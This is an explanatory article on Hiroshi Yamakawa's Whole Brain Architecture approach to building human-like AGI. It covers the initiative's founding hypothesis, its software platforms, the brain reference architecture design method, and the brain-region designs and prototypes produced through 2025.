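# Hiroshi Yamakawa's Whole Brain Architecture approach to beneficial AGI

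## The hypothesis and the founding of the initiative, 2013 to 2017

The whole brain architecture (WBA) approach is a plan for building human-like artificial general intelligence. Its proponents want to write a machine learning program for each part of the brain and connect the programs the way the brain connects those parts. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, has promoted the idea with colleagues since 2013. Since August 2015, he has done so through the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a nonprofit that he chairs.

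Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can solve a wide range of problems. In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute (*Full Transcript*, 2017), Yamakawa emphasised problems that the designers did not foresee, which a chess program or a face recogniser cannot handle. A machine learning module is a self-contained program that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into output numbers, such as a guess at what the image shows, and improves as it receives examples or rewards. A cognitive architecture is the overall plan of a mind, including its parts and what passes between them. Taniguchi (2022), whose own design was inspired by the WBA approach, treats such a plan as a hypothesis about the mechanisms behind human behaviour.

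### The central hypothesis

In 2015, *Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, by Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues, called the project's founding claim the "central hypothesis" and made testing it the project's main mission. The hypothesis is that the brain's abilities come from learning machines, each with a well-defined function, joined in a particular way, and that people can build a general-purpose machine at least as capable as a human by imitating that arrangement with artificial modules.

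Either half of the hypothesis could be true while the other is false. The brain might be a set of connected learning machines, but engineers might fail to work out what each one does. Or a machine loosely modelled on the brain might work very well even though the brain itself does not divide neatly into such parts.

Yamakawa and his colleagues have explained the idea with the same simple diagram since about 2014. The left side shows a brain with some of its large organs labelled, and the right side shows a set of software modules, one per organ, wired together and acting on the world through a body. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet that handles most perception and thought, becomes one or more deep learning modules. The basal ganglia, a cluster of structures deep in the brain, become a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The hippocampus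 becomes a memory, and the amygdala, which is important in emotion, also becomes a module. The diagram greatly simplifies the actual plan, which divides each organ into many smaller modules.

Yuuji Ichisugi of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a co-founder of the project, thought that most of the necessary knowledge already existed. Ichisugi (2014), in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that neuroscientists had computational models, though incomplete ones, of all the main organs involved in intelligence. He compared the basal ganglia to a computer's processor and the hippocampus to its memory. He also noted that the successful models of brain function were all quite ordinary algorithms. He rejected the idea that the brain runs on some undiscovered principle of information processing, calling it a modern form of vitalism, the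 old belief that living things contain a special life force.

Takahashi and colleagues were more careful, and listed what would have to be true:

- The brain has to be modular. This is less obvious than an anatomy textbook suggests. The cortex contains roughly 200 million microcolumns (small vertical groups of neurons), so heavily interconnected that if the wiring were random, two steps would link most pairs. Against that, anatomists do find distinct units at every scale, from whole organs down to subregions of the hippocampus.
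- Each module has to run on one coherent algorithm that a programmer can write down. If the only way to describe an organ is to list every neuron and every connection, the plan fails. The algorithms also have to be known by the time anyone finishes the architecture.
- Modules have to add up to more than their sum, since no single learning algorithm looks anything like human cognition. The evidence here was thin. Researchers had recently joined an image-recognition network to a language network and got a system that captions pictures, but that is only two modules.

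### Why copy the brain at all

The main argument for the approach is that it narrows the search for a working AGI design. An AGI will need many mechanisms working together, such as those for seeing, remembering and choosing actions. An engineer can choose each mechanism from many candidates and connect them in many ways, so the number of possible designs is enormous. The brain is one design that is known to work, so it makes sense to search near it. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) gives the fullest version of this argument.

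The argument's starting point, that AGI requires many mechanisms, depends on nobody having found a single theory that covers all of intelligence. That was a fair description of the field, though it does not show that no such theory exists. The argument also depends on the space being too large to search. Yamakawa concedes that a computer could explore it mechanically and says only that the necessary computation is hard to get for the time being. Cheaper computing and the large AI models of the 2020s were bound to test that premise.

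The brain also has to be general in the relevant sense. Yamakawa credits it with only "a certain degree of versatility", and Ichisugi insisted that it is specialised for the real world and could not adapt to an arbitrary environment. This limited generality is probably enough for human-like AGI.

The hypothesis depends most on the assumption that the brain's flexibility comes from its layout, at a scale that engineers can copy, and this assumption may be wrong. Ichisugi himself attributed the brain's high performance to knowledge about the world that evolution had built into it, some of it general and some specific to each area of the cortex. If he was right, a wiring diagram alone would leave out much of what makes the brain perform well, and engineers would have to recover that knowledge area by area.

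A separate argument, unrelated to search, concerns how software is designed. Programmers normally start from a purpose, break it into functions and implement each one. In 2017, Mizutani, Ueno and colleagues observed in *Whole brain architecture development based on connectomes* that this fails for a general-purpose system, which has no single purpose to break down. The brain offers instead a picture of the finished product that researchers who otherwise disagree can accept, giving them a basis for joint work. This argument would hold even if another route to AGI turned out to be faster.

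Whole Brain Architecture (WBA) differs from whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain's physical processes in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The two were evidently often confused, as the programme in BICA 2015's *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2015), a page for a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, includes a panel titled "Is WBA whole brain simulation?" Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that his group used the brain as "a coarse reference" and was not trying to understand all its intricacies. He thinks simulation would very likely produce human-like intelligence if scientists fully understood the physical processes involved. But they cannot yet record a whole brain's activity in fine enough detail, and even with the recordings they would struggle to work out the brain's functions from its biology. Using the brain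 as a coarse reference requires somebody to decide which details matter, while someone emulating a brain can include more of them and leave that question open.

The WBA group expects to need several algorithms, while other researchers look for one principle that explains all of intelligence. The disagreement is partly about scope, because Ichisugi was pursuing a unified account of the neocortex. He hypothesized that all of its fifty or so areas work as a Bayesian network, a web of variables linked by conditional probabilities.

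The WBA approach differs in degree from that of DeepMind, the London AI company founded in 2010. Yamakawa describes DeepMind as building on deep learning and reinforcement learning while referring to the brain at a fairly high level of abstraction. Its researchers could borrow an idea from neuroscience without keeping the brain's layout, whereas the WBA group wants to keep that layout. In 2017 Yamakawa still named DeepMind as an organisation with a similar approach.

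### From study group to nonprofit

Yamakawa wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning and joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992, where he worked on connecting and stacking neural networks. In the summer of 2013, he began talking with Ichisugi and with Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo about whether progress in deep learning and neuroscience had made brain-like AI feasible, as he recalled in *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか?* (2015), an interview for the advertising-industry publication Dentsu-ho. They held their first open seminar on 19 December 2013.

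Funding came through the third seminar, where Nobuo Kawakami, chairman of the internet company Dwango, took an interest in the work. Dwango had been staging matches between professional shogi (Japanese chess) players and computer programs since 2010, and Kawakami had watched the professionals find it harder and harder to win. The Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory opened in October 2014 with Yamakawa as director. He described it as a long-term investment with no particular product in mind.

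The nonprofit WBAI followed in August 2015. In *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, Arakawa and Yamakawa describe it as supporting other people's research through seminars, hackathons, teaching materials and shared software. It was to promote the approach and keep it open while the laboratory did the building. Yamakawa feared that private control of the work could prevent the resulting AGI from benefiting the public, a concern he later developed into a wider case for beneficial AI.

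Yamakawa ran the laboratory and chaired the nonprofit, WBAI. Naoya Arakawa also belonged to both and worked on nearly all the early engineering. Matsuo was vice-chair of WBAI and headed the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Koichi Takahashi, a computational biologist at the research institute RIKEN, was co-representative of WBAI and led the work on its software platform. By 2017 the seminar's Facebook group had more than 4,300 participants. WBAI also had an official target of AGI by around 2030, which Yamakawa said was the average of its members' estimates.

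### The first software

Implementing the hypothesis required software that could run many modules together. Takahashi's team found that existing robot middleware handled nested structures poorly and that data-analysis tools were poorly suited to real-time operation, so they wrote their own software, BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture).

Every module in BriCA has input ports, output ports, an internal state and an update interval. At each update, a module copies the latest outputs of the modules connected to it, computes a result in a private buffer, and then places that result on its own output ports. Because modules access shared data only briefly, many can compute at once. Modules exchange only lists of numbers, on the reasoning that signals between real brain regions are in principle just lists of firing rates.

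The team also took its speed target from biology. Neurons rarely fire more than a thousand times a second, so a delay of one per cent of a millisecond, or ten microseconds, should be negligible. The 2015 prototype passed an empty message within a single process in about a tenth of a microsecond. But Takahashi and colleagues estimated that a system on the scale of the human brain would need about 100,000 processor cores, all exchanging messages within the ten-microsecond limit, which was beyond commonly available hardware.

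For a demonstration, the team ported CITTA, an architecture that Yamakawa had designed in the 1990s, and had it explore a maze. This showed that the platform ran, but it did not test the central hypothesis, because CITTA works by stacking up intentions and does not copy the brain's organs. The team acknowledged this and wrote that they would need several cases in which two modules, and preferably three or more, did something in a brain-like arrangement that none could do alone. They also noted a problem for any such system, which is that when one module learns, its outputs change, and this can disrupt the modules that depend on them. In *BriCA* (2016), Kotone Itaya, Takahashi and colleagues presented a second version of the platform that could schedule any number of modules.

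The hackathons were meant to supply people as much as demonstrations. At the first, in September 2015, the winning team of students modelled the development of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The team presented the model at the BICA conference that November. In April 2016, around 150 people took part in the Dwango laboratory's hackathon on Life in Silico, a virtual world built on a video-game engine in which an AI agent can move about and learn. A hackathon in July covered networks that learn by predicting their next visual input. A volunteer developer community, SIG-WBA, grew out of the July hackathon and was meeting every other week by 2017.

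At the end of 2016, the initiative still lacked the architecture itself. In *Whole Brain Architecture Approach Is a Feasible Way*, Yamakawa, Osawa and Matsuo (2016) had proposed basing it on the mesoscopic connectome, a map of the brain's wiring at a scale between whole organs and single neurons. Mizutani and colleagues tried to do this in 2017. They started with the mouse because neuroscientists had much better data for rodents, and the rodent brain has an overall plan similar to the human brain's.

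They took their data from the Allen Mouse Brain Connectivity Atlas, a public collection of 2,279 experiments in which researchers injected a tracer into one brain region and recorded where it spread. From the atlas's 295 regions they chose 104, covering the neocortex, thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus, and calculated the strength of each connection from the amount of stained tissue in the region the tracer reached. For the neocortex they also estimated the direction of processing from the layers in which the tracer appeared, because building a deep learning model requires knowing which areas feed forward and which feed back.

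Their test case was a simulated mouse in a Y-shaped maze, based on a real experiment on touch. The agent had a 227-by-227-pixel camera for sight and a 10-by-10-pixel camera pointed at the floor to stand in for touch. One of two floor textures appeared at random before the fork and indicated which arm held the reward, and a wall hid the reward from view. Image-processing networks modelled the visual and touch areas of the cortex. They passed the features they extracted to a reinforcement learner, which modelled the basal ganglia and chose between turning left, turning right and going forward.

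Mizutani and colleagues built the maze and the modules but reported no scores, so it is unclear whether the simulated mouse learned the task. Even a good score would have been little evidence that the mouse's wiring helped. An engineer could have connected two image networks to one reinforcement learner without consulting the atlas, and the test did not compare this layout with one that wasn't based on the mouse brain. The lasting product was the table of connections, and turning such a table into working software takes someone who can judge what each region computes.

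Yamakawa later said a central obstacle was the shortage of people who both understand neuroscience thoroughly and can develop software. He attributed the shortage to the demanding training, and he considered the findings of neuroscience too vast to build from directly. His remedy was to have one group distill the neuroscience into a standard design document, the brain reference architecture, and have programmers who know little about the brain build from it.

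## The method for designing software from brain anatomy, 2018 to 2024

In 2021, Yamakawa described how to write and use a brain reference architecture (BRA). Its designers map the wiring of a brain region and propose what each part computes. Because most programmers cannot judge the neuroscience, he wanted reviewers to check each BRA before anyone builds software from it.

### The two halves of the design document

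The anatomical half of a BRA is the brain information flow (BIF), a directed graph (nodes joined by arrows). Each node is a circuit, which can be as large as the entire visual cortex or as small as one group of neurons, and circuits may overlap. Each arrow is a connection, a bundle of signal-carrying fibres (axons). The BIF does not describe any particular task, so projects with different aims can share it.

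The smallest node is the uniform circuit, a group of neurons of one type in one brain region. A connection can end at a circuit of any size, but it must start from a uniform circuit. The reason is that software components that exchange a value must interpret it the same way, for example as the animal's speed. In the brain, a receiving neuron biochemically recognises the type of neuron contacting it, but does not distinguish between neurons of the same type. Yamakawa therefore treats each uniform circuit as one variable in a program.

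The BIF keeps to the mesoscopic scale that Yamakawa and his colleagues had proposed in 2016. Yamakawa thinks that a map of whole organs is too coarse to reproduce behaviour, and that modelling the chemistry inside each neuron would complicate the design and use too much computing power. He also notes that in some well-studied regions, the variables in computational models match uniform circuits. This is encouraging, but the match may be weaker in the rest of the brain.

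A BIF can also record how many axons a connection contains. A designer estimates this by multiplying the number of neurons in the source area by the share that project to the target. If an area had 200,000 neurons and 5 per cent of them projected to a second area, the connection would contain about 10,000 axons. The estimate helps a programmer decide how many numbers one component should pass to the next, and it gives a rough upper limit on how much information the connection can carry.

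Public atlases provide both figures for mice, but in 2021 nobody had comprehensive neuron counts for humans. The BIF, which Yamakawa calls "chimeric", therefore mixes species. It uses mainly human data for the neocortex and a good deal of data from rodents and other primates for other regions.

The functional half of a BRA is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD). Software engineers use component diagrams to show the parts of a program and what passes between them. In an HCD, every component must match a circuit in the BIF, and every link must match a connection. The diagram is hypothetical because the brain may not work that way.

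### A worked example: the basal ganglia

Yamakawa's main example treats the basal ganglia as an actor-critic learner, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation, and the actor chooses what to do. After each action, the program works out how far the outcome differed from the critic's estimate. This difference is the temporal-difference error, or prediction error:

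prediction error = reward + (discount × value of next situation) − value of current situation

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the critic values the current situation at 0.5. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation valued at 0.2. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.68. Because the outcome was better than expected, the critic raises its estimate for the earlier situation and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action.

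The BRA links the components of this algorithm to parts of the brain, though a programmer can implement the algorithm without knowing the anatomy. The component that calculates the values of actions corresponds to a uniform circuit in the matrix, a compartment of the striatum, which is the main input structure of the basal ganglia. The component that calculates the prediction error corresponds to a group of dopamine-producing neurons in the substantia nigra, and the error itself corresponds to the dopamine signal.

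The example shows what a finished BRA looks like, but it is weak evidence that designers can produce one for a region nobody understands. Yamakawa calls the mapping well known, and he adapted his diagram partly from one the neuroscientists Y. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv published in 2008.

### Working out functions from the wiring

For most of the brain, no such account exists. Neuroscientists usually identify a circuit's function by recording its neurons and looking for activity that tracks something recognisable, such as a reward or the animal's location. This works near the senses and muscles and in a few other places. Elsewhere the signals mix information from many sources and times, and clear correlations are hard to find. The wiring is better known, at least in rodents, where anatomists have mesoscopic data for almost the whole brain. Yamakawa's procedure, structure-constrained interface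 decomposition (SCID), therefore relies mainly on wiring:

1. Record the anatomy of the region and its surroundings as a BIF.
2. Fix the exact region of interest and its overall function, and confirm that some set of components could turn the region's inputs into its outputs. As *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) notes, designers often go back and forth between this step and the anatomy.
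3. List every way of dividing the overall function into smaller ones that fits the wiring. Each is a candidate HCD.
4. Reject the candidates that conflict with other findings, whether from neuroscience, cognitive psychology, evolution or the study of development.

Yamakawa counts a study of path integration as the first use of SCID. Path integration is an animal's ability to track its position by adding up its own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. The inputs are the starting position, head direction and speed, and the output is the new position. Researchers had already located this ability in the medial entorhinal cortex, an area that relays information to the hippocampus, but they did not know which cells there performed it.

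Fukawa, Aizawa and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Core Regions for Path Integration on Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, reviewed 77 papers and drew a diagram of the medial entorhinal cortex's connections. They started with seven candidates for where path integration happens: the stellate cells and pyramidal cells of layer II, layers III, Va and Vb, and the neighbouring presubiculum and parasubiculum. They then listed what a group of cells would need to perform path integration and checked each candidate against the list.

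| Condition | Candidates ruled out | Candidates left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves | None | 7 |
| Has a route to the parts of the hippocampus that correct the result using vision | Layer II pyramidal cells, layer Va | 5 |
| Receives a forecast of the animal's speed | Layer Vb, presubiculum, parasubiculum | 2 |
| Receives the corrected position back from the hippocampus | None | 2 |
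| Receives head direction | None | 2 |
| Receives current speed | None, because the source of this signal is unknown | 2 |

That left the stellate cells of layer II and the cells of layer III. Fukawa and colleagues leaned towards the stellate cells, because animals learn locations poorly when experimenters switch those cells off, but they called this a conjecture.

The speed forecast condition removed three of the five remaining candidates, but it is also the least certain condition, because nobody had established where the brain calculates the forecast. Fukawa and colleagues had inferred, by the same kind of elimination, that this happens in layer III or layer Vb. They then ruled out layer Vb for path integration, partly by assuming that one region would not do both calculations. If either step is wrong, some of the rejected candidates become possible again. Experimenters can test whether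 neurons in the parasubiculum represent where the animal was a moment ago, which would strengthen the case for the stellate cells.

The uniform circuit also faces a difficulty because, according to the review, only about 40 per cent of the stellate cells in the medial entorhinal cortex are grid cells. If the others carry a different kind of signal, one cell type in one region does not represent a single variable. Designers could divide the cells into finer subtypes if anatomists can find subtypes that match the signals.

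The size of the region is also hard to choose. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI)'s *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) recommends a fairly wide region, because a small one with simple wiring fits too many hypotheses. But *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* (2024), which came partly from WBAI, reports that SCID does not work for very broad regions. Mapping them down to uniform circuits is a huge task, and it is hard to break an abstract ability such as imagination into functions small enough for those circuits.

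The 2024 paper's solution, function-oriented SCID, reverses the order. Designers first define the ability and list what it requires. They design components that meet those requirements, then look for a brain region to match each one. If they find no match, they divide the function differently. For imagination, the method produced five components, including a distributed memory in the neocortex and a recorder in the hippocampal formation. Designers can then apply ordinary SCID inside each region. The change makes large abilities manageable, but anatomy has less influence at the start, when designers make the biggest choices.

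Designers can also add anatomy that nobody has observed. As Yamakawa explains in *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (2022), an HCD sometimes needs a signal that no known group of neurons supplies. The designer may then register a new uniform circuit and mark its source as "makeshift". The same label covers connections that lack even indirect evidence. For published connections, the template calculates a credibility score between 0 and 1 from factors such as the species, the measurement method and how closely the studied region matches. Users can therefore see where a design is speculative. However, in every makeshift entry the function has determined the anatomy, although SCID is meant to work the other way round.

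### Does an evolved organ divide into functions?

SCID treats the brain as if an engineer had designed it, with an overall purpose that breaks down into smaller purposes. Yamakawa admits that this "might not yield desired results" for a natural organ. He argues, however, that the brain has been through natural selection, so its mechanisms often serve a purpose. He adds that computational neuroscientists already assume this whenever they derive an algorithm for a brain function.

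This reply is only partly convincing. Selection explains why the brain as a whole is useful to the animal, but it does not imply that each region has one function, or that a region's function divides along the same lines as its cell types. Evolution can reuse an old structure for several new jobs, or spread one job over many structures. The appeal to computational neuroscience is better, because that assumption has been useful for some regions, including the basal ganglia, although researchers tend to hear more about the regions where it worked than those where it failed.

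The procedure is unlikely to settle whether the brain is organised as a design proposes. Fukawa and colleagues' rule was to discard the proposed algorithm and construct another when no part of the wiring diagram met all the conditions. That is sensible for finding a hypothesis, but a designer who keeps trying will probably find some decomposition that fits, even if it is wrong. A better test would be to predict a neural signal from the hypothetical component diagram (HCD) and then look for it in an animal.

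### What a circuit can do and what the system needs

WBAI's 2024 revision of its design guide added a way to track where each claim about function comes from. A designer can work up from the neurons to find what a circuit does, or down from the overall task to find what a part of the system has to do. WBAI calls the first kind of function a capability and the second a requirement, and warns against mixing them up.

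Its example is a pair of neuron groups that inhibit each other. Suppose the first group receives an input of 0.8 and the second an input of 0.6, and each group's activity equals its input minus the other group's activity. The first group settles at 0.8 and the second at zero, because 0.6 minus 0.8 is negative and neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. If the second group's input becomes clearly stronger, the second group can silence the first instead. The circuit has this capability wherever it is in the brain, and would have it outside the brain too.

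The requirement "select an action" comes from the purpose of the whole system, and engineers could meet it in several ways. Mutual inhibition is one of them, but only if the two inputs represent the strength of two possible actions and the output goes to something that can carry out the winning action. The same circuit could also choose between two interpretations of a blurry image. To show that the circuit's capability meets the requirement, a designer has to trace what its input and output signals mean.

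The function realization graph (FRG) records this reasoning as a hierarchy, with the region's overall function at the top, smaller functions below it, and the components of the HCD at the bottom. Yamakawa's manual gives controlling the extinction of fear as an example of a high-level requirement and maintaining a non-fear state as a lower one. For each node, designers can explain how the capabilities support the requirements, and by October 2024 the template also had a language model assess those explanations. An FRG makes a weak step easier to spot, but designers still have to find any missing evidence about what a signal means, which is usually harder.

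### Building the software and checking it

Learning components often behave in ways their designers did not intend, and the problem gets much worse when several learn together. Yamakawa addresses this with stub-driven development, in which programmers first build the whole system from stubs, simple components that follow fixed rules and do not learn. Once the system runs, they replace the stubs with learning components one at a time. For the basal ganglia, a programmer might start with a fixed table of action values, check that the loop works, and then replace the table with a component that learns the values. If the system then breaks, the new component is the most likely cause, which makes faults easier to find. The method does not stop learning modules from disrupting one another, a problem the BriCA team had warned about.

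Yamakawa separates two questions about whether the result resembles a brain. One is whether the BRA agrees with neuroscience, which he calls adequacy. The other is whether the software agrees with the BRA, which he calls fidelity. He lists four ways to test fidelity:

- **Structural similarity:** how well the layout of the software matches the BIF.
- **Functional similarity:** how well a component behaves as the HCD says it should during a task, for example in its timing.
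- **Activity reproducibility:** how well a component's behaviour reproduces features of the neural activity in the matching brain circuit.
- **Performance:** how well the complete software does its job.

He also suggests deliberately damaging part of the software and comparing the result with the effects of brain injury or mental illness. Activity reproducibility and the damage test are the most informative, because they compare the software with biological evidence. A program can score perfectly on functional similarity and still be nothing like the brain if the HCD is wrong. Performance is weak evidence of resemblance, since a program with no biological basis could perform equally well. In 2021 Yamakawa still described developing behavioural tests as an important future task.

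Fidelity matters for merge development, the plan for combining separate programs into one general system. Yamakawa illustrates it with two tasks. In the first, component A receives the input and component E produces the output. In the second, B receives the input and F produces the output. Both tasks need similar processing in the middle, but two teams working independently would write it differently, making it hard to tell which pieces overlap. If both teams build from a BRA, each program has components C and D that correspond to the same two brain circuits, so the teams know what to merge. They can keep whichever version has the higher fidelity, or write a new algorithm that combines the strengths of both.

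The aim is for the system to apply what it learns in one task to another, as an AGI must be able to do. But the teams can use a shared brain circuit only to decide where to merge components, not how. Yamakawa acknowledges that two components for the same circuit may perform different functions, because each team followed a different HCD. Keeping the higher-scoring version could then make the system fail at the other task. Writing a combined algorithm avoids this, but may itself be a research problem.

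Contradictory HCDs make merging harder still. Neuroscientists often have rival hypotheses they cannot yet rule out, so Yamakawa allows designers to register several conflicting HCDs for one region if each passes review. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative treats a single surviving candidate as a possible sign that the designer has not listed enough. Spare candidates are useful when designers later join regions, because the first choice for one region may not fit its neighbours.

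This tolerance keeps the project from committing to a wrong theory too early, but it brings back some of the enormous design space that copying the brain was supposed to shrink. Three candidates for each of ten regions give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Many would fail because their signals do not match, but someone still has to identify them. Programmers also have to make part of the choice, although the BRA was meant to spare them from judging neuroscience. A fidelity score is also less informative when a program can be faithful to one HCD but not to its rival.

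Yamakawa's 2021 route to AGI has four milestones. The first is a BIF for almost the whole brain, the second is an HCD with the same coverage, and the third is a single piece of software built to match. For the fourth, researchers run that software in a virtual environment and search for a working AGI among designs close to the brain's, updating the constraints as neuroscience advances. Even a complete set of the brain's mechanisms, all working together, might therefore fall short of AGI. Yamakawa accepts this and expects researchers to see what is missing once they reach that point.

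## What has been built and its place in Japanese research, 2020 to 2026

By the end of 2025, Yamakawa's group and its collaborators had built a database of brain wiring, a website for reviewing designs, detailed designs for several brain regions, and a few working models. Their publications do not show that they had reached any of the four milestones he set in 2021.

According to *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model*, only the hippocampal formation (the hippocampus and the cortex next to it) had data ready for that project's models in 2021. Designers were still mapping the wiring for eye movement, the basal ganglia, the cerebellum and the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex. The amygdala, midbrain and pons still needed designs.

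### Collecting the wiring

The group stores its anatomical data in WholeBIF, a database meant to cover the entire brain. Designers following Yamakawa's manual look there first for the circuits and connections they need. They add any that are missing to their own spreadsheet, along with the supporting papers. Automatic checks in the spreadsheet catch some errors, and a reviewer looks for others. An administrator can then copy the additions into WholeBIF so that the next designer does not have to search the same papers.

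Finished designs go to BRAES (2023), the Brain Reference Architecture Editorial System, a website for submitting, reviewing and publishing them. The site opened in February 2023. Anyone may reuse the designs under an open licence.

Reading the anatomical literature by hand is slow, so the group began using large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to search papers for descriptions of brain regions and their connections. The group had entered data from about 250 papers by its report for the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, KAKEN's public record of a government grant to Yamakawa. The publication list in the University of Tokyo's *Brain-Inspired Intelligence* also includes a 2023 project to extract connections from circuit diagrams in papers.

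The grant record gives no error rate for this work and no estimate of how much of the brain's wiring the 250 papers cover. Accuracy matters because designers use the wiring to reject hypotheses, so a false connection can let a wrong design through and a missing one can rule out the right design. The group rates the credibility of its entries, but without published results it is hard to know how well the ratings work.

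In *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*, Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) wrote that covering the rest of the brain would require automatic extraction from the literature, and proposed a plan for developing the technology. The group also wants language models to automate part of the functional design and check the result. A language model can detect contradictions in an explanation, but a coherent explanation may still be wrong about the brain.

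*Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan for finishing the whole architecture. Most of the work since has gone into the wiring and functional diagrams, the subjects of the first two milestones from 2021. The third milestone, a single piece of software covering almost the whole brain, looks much further away. In May 2025, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues acknowledged in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems".

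Their proposed remedy, BITS, is a procedure for turning a design into tested software. For each uniform circuit, programmers choose between simulated spiking neurons, which are closer to biology, and an ordinary neural network, which needs less computing power. They then run the fidelity and damage tests that Yamakawa suggested in 2021.

### What the designs predict

The most ambitious designs cover the six-layered circuit found throughout the mammalian neocortex. The human neocortex consists of millions of roughly similar copies of this circuit, so a correct account of one would explain a large part of the brain. Naohiro Yamauchi works on this problem with Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. In January 2025, they and members of Yamakawa's group published two designs. One explains how the circuit could infer what is happening in the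 world, and the other explains how it could select an action.

*Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference* (Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues) and *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsDecisionMaking* (Yamauchi and colleagues) assign these signals to the main excitatory cells. IT cells project mostly within the cortex and to the striatum, while PT cells also project to the brainstem and spinal cord.

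| Cells | Signal when inferring | Signal when deciding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 2 IT | Adjusted sensory evidence | Value of each action |
| Layer 3 IT | Prediction | Prediction |
| Layer 4 excitatory | Sensory evidence | Reward |
| Layer 5 IT | Expectation before the new evidence | Value of the current situation |
| Layer 5 PT | Updated belief | Preference among actions |
| Layer 6 IT | Most probable state | Chosen action |

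The inference design uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. Suppose an animal hears a rustle. Before the sound, it expected wind with a probability of 0.6 and a predator with a probability of 0.4. The probability of the sound is 0.2 if the cause is wind and 0.8 if it is a predator. Multiplying the two probabilities for each cause gives 0.12 for wind and 0.32 for a predator. Inhibitory neurons rescale these numbers so that they add up to one, giving about 0.27 and 0.73, and layer 6 outputs "predator".

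The decision design compares each action's value with the average. If fleeing has a value of 5, staying has a value of 2, and the two actions have equal weight, the situation's value is the average, 3.5. Fleeing is 1.5 above that average and staying is 1.5 below it, so layer 6 selects fleeing.

Experimenters could test the inference design by playing an animal the same sound while changing how strongly the animal expects it. Layer 4 should respond the same way each time, because it carries only the evidence. The response of the PT cells in layer 5 should change with the expectation, because they combine it with the evidence. If layer 4's response also changed, its assigned function would be wrong or at least incomplete. Yamauchi and colleagues present their designs as a source of testable hypotheses like this one, but they ran no experiments.

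Together, the designs also raise a problem for the method. A uniform circuit is supposed to carry a single variable, yet the excitatory cells of layer 4 carry sensory evidence in one design and reward in the other. Perhaps different areas of the cortex use the same circuit for different jobs. If so, designers would need evidence beyond the circuit's internal wiring to determine which job a given area does.

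The wiring also constrained these designs less than it might seem, because Yamauchi and colleagues chose the algorithms first and then selected connections that could carry them out. They used only connections that earlier studies had verified, but left some of those out. They also warn that researchers have missed many connections to inhibitory neurons because current methods detect them poorly.

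The amygdala design concerns learned fear. A rat that receives a shock after a tone learns to fear the tone, and loses this fear, at least for a while, if the tone keeps coming without the shock. In the fear-extinction example from Yamakawa's manual, a group of inhibitory neurons maintains the non-fear state through continuous output. If this is right, the neurons should stay active after the rat has lost its fear, and switching them off should bring the fear back.

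Researchers at Ritsumeikan University and their collaborators have since joined an amygdala design to one for the hippocampus. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of AF24Hippocampus-Amygdala*, published by Akira Taniguchi, Fujii and colleagues in January 2025, presents the combined wiring, including the connections they added between the two regions. They describe the combined design as a basis for defining functions that involve both fear and place. It is a useful test of whether designs in the shared format fit together, but it does not yet test merge development, which requires combining working programs.

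The vestibulo-ocular reflex keeps vision steady by turning the eyes against the movement of the head. If the head turns right at 30 degrees a second, the eyes turn left at about the same speed. In *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NM24VestibuloOcularReflex*, Mizuguchi, Tawatsuji and Yamakawa (2024) divided the reflex into smaller functions and matched them to clusters of neurons in the brainstem. Some functions had no matching structure, so the researchers proposed new structures that anatomists can look for. This is one of the more direct tests of the method. Finding the structures would be good evidence that designers can learn about the brain by working backwards from function.

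### Software that runs

The broadest attempt at working software is the whole brain probabilistic generative model, which Tadahiro Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan University proposed with Yamakawa, Doya and others. A probabilistic generative model describes statistically how hidden causes produce the data a system observes. For a robot, the hidden cause might be a cup, and the data might include an image, the feel of the handle and the word "cup". A robot that learns to predict all three can form a category for cups without anyone labelling its data.

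The researchers want to build many such models and join them with a software framework called Neuro-SERKET. Suppose a vision module and a speech module share a variable for the type of object. The vision module calculates the probability of each type and sends the results to the speech module, which combines them with evidence from the audio and sends back a revised estimate. Both modules learn from the result. Programmers can therefore reuse existing modules that learn in different ways, which is probably easier than designing one learning procedure for the whole system.

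The brain's wiring is full of loops, but this kind of model requires a graph without any. The researchers therefore treat a signal that returns to its source as an input to the next time step.

In 2019, Kazuki Miyazawa and colleagues built a prototype that combined modules for forming categories, learning language and learning from reward. A real robot used it to learn words and actions at the same time. They based the prototype on Doya's 1999 theory that the cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum each specialise in a different type of learning, rather than on a brain reference architecture (BRA). In November 2025, Akira Taniguchi, in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, still described connecting the prototype to BRA-driven development as the next step.

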